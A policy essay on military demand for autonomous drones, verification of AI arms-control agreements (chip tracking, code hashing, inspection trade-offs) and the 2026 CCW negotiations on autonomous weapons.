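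Other armies are studying the war in Ukraine. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, included an article on Ukrainian defence innovation in *The Modern War Journal* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the US military was slow to apply "lessons from modern battlefields".

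The Pentagon's budget request suggests that it values drones highly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department wanted up to $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The comparison exaggerates the growth because the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the department requested $75 billion altogether for drones and defences against them. That is about 5% of the total request.

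These figures are requests that Congress may not grant. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War sought $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion as mandatory funding, outside the regular annual budget. The administration hoped to get it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. In late November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel, said Congress was "out of time" for such a bill (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

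The cuts the Pentagon would accept are better evidence of its priorities than its budget requests. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that it would put cheap drones first if the $350 billion fell through, and Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to fund them. Senators have focused less exclusively on drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget. It lists drones among its priorities, but about $50 billion of that sum seems to be for missiles and missile defence.

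On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Reuters linked it to a shift from costly conventional weapons towards cheaper autonomous systems (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The command does not exist yet, and Congress must authorise it. An internal memo set 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial capability (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Its start-up money was meant to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, 2026).

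Drone budgets are an imperfect measure of the demand for autonomy, because remotely piloted drones also count as unmanned. The new command's approved mission is to build "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy lose more money than the attack costs. It could do much of that with remotely piloted drones. Hegseth's AI strategy is more explicit about autonomy. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes plans for an "AI-first" force, including a project called Swarm Forge that would test tactics for fighting with and against autonomous swarms.

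China publishes no comparable breakdown of its military spending, so its demand is harder to measure. According to Small Wars Journal, China announced that one soldier could control 200 drones, after an American test in which one person controlled 110. Nobody can steer 200 drones individually, so software would have to do most of the flying. The announcement gives little information about who chooses the targets and doesn't show how the drones would perform in combat, but the rivalry over numbers fits the drone game reasonably well.

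Nobody yet knows how useful autonomous swarms would be in a war between major powers. In this respect they resemble poison gas in 1914, before armies had used it on a large scale, more than gas in 1939. Germany experimented with gas partly because it feared that France would develop gas weapons first, and a false report of a French gas shell may have added to that fear.

The new American command could also speed up the dependence on AI weapons that Canfil warns about. Vincent reports that the Pentagon's plan for the command includes career fields for robotics. If Congress approves it, officers' promotions and budgets will depend on the weapons a treaty might limit.

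### The interest in weapons that obey

Despite this demand, every military has an interest in avoiding weapons that attack friendly troops, fail to stop when ordered or start a fight that nobody chose. ARI argues that the features that make autonomy useful also carry great risk, and it wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. It presents the minimum as a way to preserve military effectiveness, so a general could support it without any interest in disarmament.

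But a rule of that kind binds only one country. The same is true of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the department has put on a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A state that wants reliable weapons can test them, train its crews and reject what fails, whatever its rivals do.

Successful testing may even weaken the case for a mutual limit. Suppose that a state deploying unreliable drones loses 1.5 points in the first game through accidents and lost control. Deploying alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and deploying against an armed rival is worth −0.5, less than the 0 from holding back. Both states therefore hold back without a treaty. If engineers reduce the loss to 0.5, deploying alone is worth 3.5 and deploying against an armed rival is worth 0.5, so both states deploy.

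The argument for mutual limits is stronger when one side's error harms the other. The German crews who bombed London in August 1940 did so by accident, against their leaders' policy, but Britain had no way to know that. A patrol drone that fires on a foreign ship by mistake could also look deliberate, so each government has some interest in the reliability of its rival's weapons as well as its own.

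That interest has limits, because a state at war would want the enemy's drones to crash or attack the wrong tank. Sharing good testing methods in peacetime might also help a rival build better weapons. The shared interest is therefore strongest where a single malfunction could start or widen a war, as with nuclear forces or armed vessels operating near each other in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous ships should behave around other vessels, which would not limit how many drones a navy could buy.

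## Checking compliance when the weapon is software

In the late 1980s, American inspectors had to tell two Soviet missiles apart without removing them from their canisters. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose range was too long for the treaty to cover. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The Soviet Union could therefore have shipped a banned SS-20 as a permitted SS-25.

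Inspectors could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 inside a closed canister because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so different patterns of neutrons came through the canister wall. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type in the summer of 1989, while Soviet escorts confirmed the data. Later teams took readings outside a canister and compared them with the benchmark. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise the Soviets had to open the canister. Whatever the readings showed, inspectors could also pick one canister at random to look inside. At the Votkinsk plant, which had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s, up to 30 Americans kept watch day and night. They could scan outgoing railcars and look into eight canisters a year, but they could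 not enter the plant.

These checks worked because nobody can turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 overnight. But an overnight software update can let a drone pick its own targets, which can bring it within the GGE's characterization of an autonomous weapon without any change that a camera or neutron detector could register. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, points out that an army could alter the code immediately after an inspection. It could then restore the old code before the next inspection.

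Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that missile treaties relied on physical measurements that outside experts could repeat, while AI has no comparable test that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Even with full access to a neural network, researchers can't yet understand it well enough to determine what it will do. This makes it much harder to check compliance with a rule that an AI system must never escalate a conflict. A rule that a human must approve each attack is easier to check, because an inspector can ask where the order to fire comes from without understanding how the software recognises a tank.

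### What inspectors see besides the violation

Physical checks also caused disputes. In The Moscow Times (2015), an American inspector recalled a standoff at Votkinsk in which the Soviets wanted a missile to leave unscanned. The Soviets opened the canister, and the Americans shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, which pointed to a permitted SS-25. The Soviets then demanded again that it leave without a scan. According to NIPP's *From the Archives 5.4* (2026), a later dispute over a newer missile ended with the right to image the canister's contents reduced to "selective imaging". A full scan would show that a missile wasn't an SS-20, but it could also reveal a good deal about the missile inside.

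*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory on this problem. It argues that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states fail to limit arms, because a state could dispel that fear by admitting inspectors. States refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. An agreement therefore requires monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating but does not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no agreement, even when both sides would gain from one.

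Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended the programmes that the United States suspected, but Iraq kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were presidential palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Washington was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

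Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Governments did limit battleships in that period, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. In the first Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides agreed after negotiators limited continuous monitoring to one factory on each side and found a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

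Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and several of the governments had other reasons to arm.

### How likely must detection be?

A small calculation shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *p* if the others catch and punish it. If they catch it with probability *q*, cheating is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qp* on average. Compliance is worth 0, so cheating doesn't pay when

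*q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *p*).

Inspectors must catch at least 60% of violations when the gain is 6 and the loss is 4, but only about 11% when the gain is 0.5 and the loss stays the same. The larger gain resembles that from a drone that wins battles. The smaller one resembles that from a weapon its owner hardly wants, such as automatic nuclear launch under the original payoffs of the earlier game.

Monitoring also exposes the inspected state's secrets. Suppose the agreement is worth 3 to that state, and monitoring that caught every violation would reveal secrets worth *c*. If the damage grows in proportion to the detection rate, the state will accept a rate of up to 3/*c*.

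| Situation | Detection needed | Most the inspected state accepts | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temptation, *c* = 4 | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| High temptation, *c* = 6 | 60% | 50% | No |
| High temptation, *c* = 6, but satellites already catch 20% | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Low temptation, *c* = 6 | 11% | 50% | Yes |

In the second row, both states want a deal but can't reach one. Satellites make a deal possible in the third row because they provide some information without inspectors, so the inspected state has less to reveal. Harsher punishment can also help. If *p* rises from 4 to 9, the detection rate needed in the second row falls to 40%, which the inspected state would accept. But sanctions and rearmament also hurt the states that use them, so a state considering cheating may doubt that they would follow through.

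False alarms raise the probability of detection needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *f*, that state loses *fp* on average, and the required probability of detection rises to (*g* + *fp*)/(*g* + *p*). With *f* at 25%, it goes from 60% to 70% in the high-temptation case. False alarms are especially likely with software because engineers constantly update it for innocent reasons.

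The calculation is cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. Their model leaves out weapons that a state would not build even without an agreement, which may be the most important case for some uses of military AI.

### Which technologies resist inspection

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Being dual-use cannot fully explain the difference, because almost every military technology has civilian uses. The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe applied the two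 measures to 24 weapons technologies and 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Example | What states managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Several agreements, at first without inspectors |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Warships | Limits that national intelligence could check |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Nuclear material | Intrusive inspections by an international agency |
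| Hard to tell apart | High | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970 | Repeated talks and no agreement |

The anti-satellite case is the closest to AI. During the 1970s, spacecraft that could approach and repair satellites became able to wreck them too, and satellites became central to both armies and businesses. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help but would carry an unacceptable risk of disclosure.

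Vaynman and Volpe place these weapons in what they call a dead zone, and expect AI to end up there too. Armies and companies use similar models, the differences between them lie deep in the code, and the code is near the centre of both military and commercial competition. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, and accept that a violation will come to light only after it has done damage.

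The forecast is reasonable, but their data do not test it. They left out technologies that only serve as parts of weapons or improve them, which would exclude most AI. Drones and cyber weapons are in the data, and both fell in the dead zone. But that zone has only five cases, and the drone case begins in 2006, so diplomats have had little time to prove it wrong.

The missile case also shows how hard it is to isolate a technology's effect. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and the first strategic arms agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the fact that nuclear missiles moved into silos while space rockets kept launching from open pads, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both changes made compliance easier to check. The second offers some hope for AI, since states can sometimes make a military technology easier to recognise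 by changing how they deploy it.

### When a better sensor makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring technology can ease one verification problem while making another worse. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. Records of chip use would reveal undeclared runs. With good enough analysis, they might also show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers for war. Because its rival can store the records, the inspected state must also consider what future AI could extract from them.

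So the inspected state hands over less information, which leaves the other side less certain. Treaty opponents in the other state use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Daley's example is the nuclear test ban of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than seismologists' calculations. The treaty the parties signed did not ban underground tests.

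Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing a monitoring system to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected and kept. The INF neutron detector came close to this, since inspectors used it to answer one question about a missile and both sides recorded the data. That case suggests the loop isn't inevitable. But the Americans accepted that the Soviets could hide some violations, and Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filtering would work for AI against a determined state.

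### Finding the chips

Most technical proposals of the past two years deal with the large computers that train AI models. They are meant mainly for agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general models, rather than on weapons. The table roughly summarizes these proposals and two older ideas for weapons.

| Method | What it would detect | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Large undeclared data centres | In use |
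| Timed replies from chips | Chips that have left their declared location | Possible within about a year |
| Visits to data centres | Missing, extra or fake chips | In use for export controls |
| Rerunning declared jobs, with sensors on cables and power supplies | Computations that differ from those declared | Needs years of research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Available, with uncertain results |
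| Fingerprints of weapon software | Code that has changed since an inspection | The mathematics exists, a trusted device does not |
| Inspection of a weapon's firing controls | Paths by which AI could order an attack | A concept that needs redesigned weapons |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into keeping monitored chips honest, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could do better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier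 AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that an agreement would very probably cover the big clusters, but that a cheat might keep small secret ones.

A trusted server can help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, though the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

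Avellar and Grunewald also rate visits as highly effective, but describe how inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with genuine-looking serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment is running.

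These methods are for export controls, where the seller can make access a condition of the sale. China would have no such reason to let American servers query chips it makes itself. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out questions of sovereignty, which Coe and Vaynman consider decisive.

### Confirming what a computation was for

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips have been used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to check. A data centre declares its jobs, and the other side reruns a sample of them on a computer that both sides trust. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little time is left for a large secret training run. Another option is to restrict the cables between groups of chips, so that a group can still be used to answer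 users' questions but can't usefully join a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start with physical access now, but that most of the technical tools need years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are optimistic for the longer term. They propose six largely independent layers of checking: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need the least preparation. The chip features, network taps and sensors will probably be open to evasion until engineers have built them and tested them with attacks.

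*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, at the one link it must pass through, to avoid opening the computers. Inspectors could later compare this raw evidence with what the operator had declared.

These checks don't reveal a military purpose very well. Even if they prove that a company trained an image-recognition model of the declared size on the declared data, the model might sort parcels or find tanks. An army could also retrain a parcel-sorting model to find tanks later, using far less computing than the original training. A treaty that capped the largest training runs might slow military AI in general, but it would not show whether a drone is set to fire without human permission.

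### Checking the weapon itself

A large training run is easier to monitor because of its physical scale. Baker and colleagues limit their study to runs that use thousands of chips for months, which need power, cooling, buildings and staff. The finished model can be small enough to run aboard a drone and is very easy to copy. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips in weapons, as Mittelsteadt suggests for large drones and vehicles, but a small drone may need only an ordinary processor. This check is therefore most likely to miss the weapons that dozens of states can afford.

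Mittelsteadt's other proposals do not require inspectors to read all the software. A drone's systems would be divided into sealed zones, which stay secret, and open zones, which inspectors may examine. The controls that release the weapon would be in an open zone. The drone would pass if the order to fire could reach those controls only from the operator's radio link. If the order could also come from a sealed zone, inspectors would have to assume that AI might send it. Current weapons are not divided this cleanly, so armies would have to redesign them. Even then, an inspector examining the drone could not tell whether a person or another computer was sending orders over the link.

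To catch later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the code. A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. Mittelsteadt runs the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through such a function and gets a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. An inspector could keep a hash of the drone's secret software without learning what the software does, and compare it with a new hash of the drone's code a year later.

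Hashing still has two weaknesses. A hash shows that software has changed but not how, so inspectors cannot tell a repair to the battery software from a forbidden targeting mode unless the hash covers only the firing controls. The device that computes the hash must read the code the weapon actually runs, because a cheat could give it a clean copy instead. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that monitors the faint radio emissions of a drone's processor and raises an alarm when they change. Researchers have detected malicious software this way more than 99% of the time, but ageing circuits, power lines and the radar jammers common on battlefields can all affect the signal.

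The same mathematics could seal a log of each attack. A drone unit would record who approved what and when, and immediately send a hash of the log to a third party. After a disputed attack, the government could release the log, and anyone could check that nobody had changed it since. The hash would not prove that the log was originally true, but it would still be useful because a government that wanted to lie would have to do so before it knew which attack would cause a scandal.

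A stronger version would put a secure processor beside the weapon's AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this for military systems and finds that if the device only reports compliance, its owner can switch it off at any moment and then break the rule. A device that enforces the rule would guarantee future compliance, but commanders would have reason to fear that it might block a legitimate shot or that the enemy might learn to trigger it.

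### Do agreements need verification?

The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that states don't need an inspection system to agree on a ban. In 1972 they agreed to ban a whole class of weapons, and the convention still has no standing inspection system. Biology is hard to inspect because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections, but it failed over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

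The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty thus had the least effect on the member whose restraint mattered most. Many other members have probably kept it because they never wanted biological weapons, which are hard to control or use on a battlefield. Coe and Vaynman's model excludes this case. An unverified treaty can still be useful to such states because it sets out a norm and gives them grounds to accuse a violator.

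The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took the opposite approach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which members declare their plants and stocks, inspectors visit and take samples, and lists of chemicals determine how closely each chemical is monitored. Members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Any member may also demand a surprise inspection of another member it suspects of cheating.

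Inspections did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. Chlorine is harder to control than sarin because states may keep it for civilian use. The inspectors were much better at confirming what states had declared than at preventing them from using chemicals they had kept or could buy.

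The chemical and biological weapons conventions are an imperfect test of how much verification matters. A chemical arsenal fills depots that inspectors can count, while a biological one can start from a vial, so the weapon that was easier to check got the stronger verification system. The conventions still show that states will sign without verification, and that a signature alone is poor evidence of compliance by a state that badly wants the weapon. Battleship limits between the world wars also had no inspectors, but every navy could see its rivals' shipyards.

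Autonomous drones are hard to limit because armies want them and spies can't count software. A limit on how many drones a state owns would be easier to check than a limit on what their software may do, but it would also cover remotely piloted drones. Violating a rule about how drones are used would leave some evidence, such as wreckage, radio intercepts, or a drone that attacks a new target after jamming has cut its link to its operator. But a government accused of breaking the rule could blame a malfunction, and its accuser would need the drone's code or a sealed log to show otherwise.

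## Autonomous weapons: partial bans and the rule of consensus

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons propose two tiers, prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest. Such a treaty would leave logistics, intelligence and most other military AI alone, and armies could keep many autonomous weapons. This narrower scope has not been enough to produce a treaty so far. In November 2026, after twelve years of talks, the parties to the CCW agreed only to write a text by 2028 and to decide later whether it will be legally binding.

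The second tier exists because a partial ban can seem to approve whatever it leaves out. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, warns against an instrument that covers some autonomous weapons and leaves others unregulated. It argues that states refused to take that risk with anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also backs two tiers.

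The ICRC has promoted the best-known version since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and those that target people, and it would limit where and when armies may use the rest, and against which targets. The three parts differ considerably in how much states would give up and in how far they go beyond existing law.

| Part | What it would rule out, for example | Supporters | Resistance | In the GGE's September 2026 report? |
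|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable systems | A swarm that keeps learning in the field and changes what it attacks | ICRC and many states; China for a much narrower class | Russia and the United States, which see no need for new law | No |
| Ban on targeting people | A gun that fires at anyone its software classes as a soldier | ICRC, campaigners and some states | Most of the large military powers | No |
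| Limits on targets, duration and area | A drone that hunts vehicles across a province for a week | Nearly everyone, in general terms | Russia and the United States, if the limits are binding | Yes, without numbers |

### Weapons that nobody can predict

The first ban the ICRC proposes would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The usual example is a weapon that keeps learning after deployment. A weapon with fixed software can also be unpredictable if the battlefield differs from the places where engineers tested it.

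The case for the ban starts from a commander's legal duty to judge, before an attack, whether the target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will strike can't make either judgement.

Russia argued at the November conference that existing international humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, according to Jurist. That law does forbid indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit. On this view, a new ban would be redundant.

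Almost everyone in Geneva accepts that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but not that those laws are sufficient. One existing rule requires attackers to call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A pilot watching a screen clearly has to obey it, but when a munition is circling unsupervised, nobody is there to notice that the target is civilian, and the rule doesn't clearly require somebody to watch. Most governments at the conference made the broader point that nobody designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Their argument is stronger than the opposing one, although this example supports a duty to supervise more directly than it supports a ban on unpredictable weapons.

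According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account of the conference, the ICRC noted that the ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not make it into the GGE's final text. The ban should have been easy to agree on because such weapons have little military value, since generals don't want weapons that surprise them.

One likely reason is that nobody has agreed how to measure unpredictability. Under a strict reading, a ban could cover any weapon that recognises targets with a neural network, so a government cannot tell how much it would have to give up. Another likely reason is that accepting any specific ban means conceding that existing law has a gap. Russia's conduct in November fits the second reason better, because Russia reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" before states had agreed what to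 prohibit.

### Weapons that target people

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new law, because soldiers are lawful targets and an army may kill them with a rifle, a shell or a piloted drone. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could still find and destroy a tank with three people inside, but it could not target the same people once they had climbed out.

Supporters argue on moral grounds that a machine should not reduce a person to a pattern of data and then kill based on it, which the coalition Stop Killer Robots calls "digital dehumanisation". Their practical argument is that a person's legal status, unlike a tank's, can change in seconds, for example when a soldier surrenders or collapses from a wound. An armed person may also be a civilian, such as a farmer who has picked up a rifle to guard some sheep.

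The share of an autonomous weapon's targets that are civilians can depend heavily on where it is used. Suppose, in an invented example, that a weapon recognises 90% of fighters and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters. In a town of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, it would flag 18 fighters and about 20 civilians, so more than half of its targets would be civilians. Along a stretch of front with 95 fighters and 5 civilians, the same weapon would flag about 86 fighters and, on average, 0.1 civilians, or about one civilian in every 850 targets.

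Opponents of a ban can also cite that result, since a rule that kept the weapon out of towns would prevent most of the errors. But the calculation does not account for surrender. If ten of the 95 fighters have put up their hands and the software detects only uniforms and rifles, it will still flag nine of them. Killing those nine would be unlawful, and no limit on where the weapon is used would prevent it.

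The United States made a more general case for autonomy in a working paper of 4 November 2026, arguing that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first claim is plausible for guidance. Software that steers a munition through the last kilometre after jamming has cut the link to its operator may hit the intended truck instead of the house beside it. But choosing the truck as a target is a different task, and accurate guidance is weak evidence that software can do it well.

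Fewer errors per attack may also not reduce total harm. Suppose a piloted drone harms a civilian in one in ten attacks and an autonomous one in one in twenty. An army that no longer needs a pilot for each drone might carry out 300 attacks instead of 100, and harm 15 civilians instead of 10. But if the drones replaced artillery fire on the same town, the total could fall sharply. The American argument therefore depends on what autonomous weapons would replace and how often armies would use them. It is also a weak objection to limits on use, since "properly used" presumably means used within some limits.

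A ban on targeting people would most disadvantage states that expect infantry to attack them. Two EU diplomats told Politico that South Korea, which has North Korea's army across its land border, was among the states that resisted binding rules in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Finland, Poland and the Baltic states had a similar reason for leaving the landmine treaty. A ban would be even harder to apply to a robotic gun such as the Bullfrog, because its owner could promise to use it only against drones, then switch modes when infantry attacked.

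### Limits on targets, duration and area

States have made the most progress on limits. The elements the GGE adopted in September keep the December draft's call for limits on targets, duration and area and for a way to shut the weapons down. Under these elements, armies should also keep the weapons under responsible human command and guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. States also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

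The main reason to limit time and area together is that the expected number of civilian encounters grows with the product of the two. Suppose a commander checks that an area is empty of civilians before launching a weapon, and that a civilian vehicle then drives into each square kilometre once every ten hours on average. A weapon that searches three square kilometres for 40 minutes would meet an average of 0.2 vehicles. One that searches 30 square kilometres for ten hours would meet 30, or 150 times as many, because the area is ten times larger and the time fifteen times longer.

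The objection to limits on time and area is that some military tasks, such as hunting mobile missile launchers, require long searches over wide areas. Any fixed number would also be too strict for the open sea and too loose for a city. The elements therefore call for suitable limits but let each government set the numbers. The United States could accept that wording without giving up much, because its own policy on autonomous weapons already limits time and area.

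The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacks on a delivery truck carrying shells or a house that an enemy staff has moved into, since both become military only through the way people use them. Software can recognize a tank by its shape, but it can't detect what is in a truck. A person could still choose a particular truck and send a drone after it, because that drone would not count as autonomous under the GGE's characterization. Armies could object that an enemy would respond to the rule by moving its ammunition in delivery trucks, but the rule would restrict them less than it first appears to, at least while operators can see the target for long enough to choose it.

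### From informal meetings to a set of elements

CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group produced little at first. In 2019, the guidance on future legal, technological and military work was cut from the draft report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*. In 2023, fourteen delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines but no major military power, submitted a complete draft protocol, which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023).

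The group's mandates have changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW 2022), and in 2023 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW 2025). It was to draft these elements without prejudging the instrument's nature, so it could discuss a treaty's contents while leaving open whether there would be one.

The General Assembly voted repeatedly on autonomous weapons during those years. On 6 November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). That resolution, from Austria and 30 co-sponsors, asked the CCW to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The October 2026 resolution went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an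 instrument". It passed by 163 to 5, with Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voting against it and China abstaining.

These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because "an instrument" need not be binding, and a government could vote yes but prefer voluntary guidelines. A better measure comes from halfway through the November conference, when Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. That is still a large majority of the CCW's 128 parties, if most of the 98 belong to the convention.

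On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its report by consensus, as its chair later confirmed in a UN transcript. A week earlier the ICRC had called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep all of them, but delegations then removed several. In a later paper for the November conference, the ICRC complained that the group had not agreed on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had mostly restated general principles of the law.

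### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, which can start work on a new protocol. Before the seventh, governments had proposed quite different plans for autonomous weapons. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, offered a compromise on timing.

| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
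|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over speaking time for observers, chiefly the European Union. Russia wanted to confine them to a single slot at the end of the day, and to end that slot if any party called a statement political. The EU had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of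 procedure, and worked in informal sessions to get around the Russian veto.

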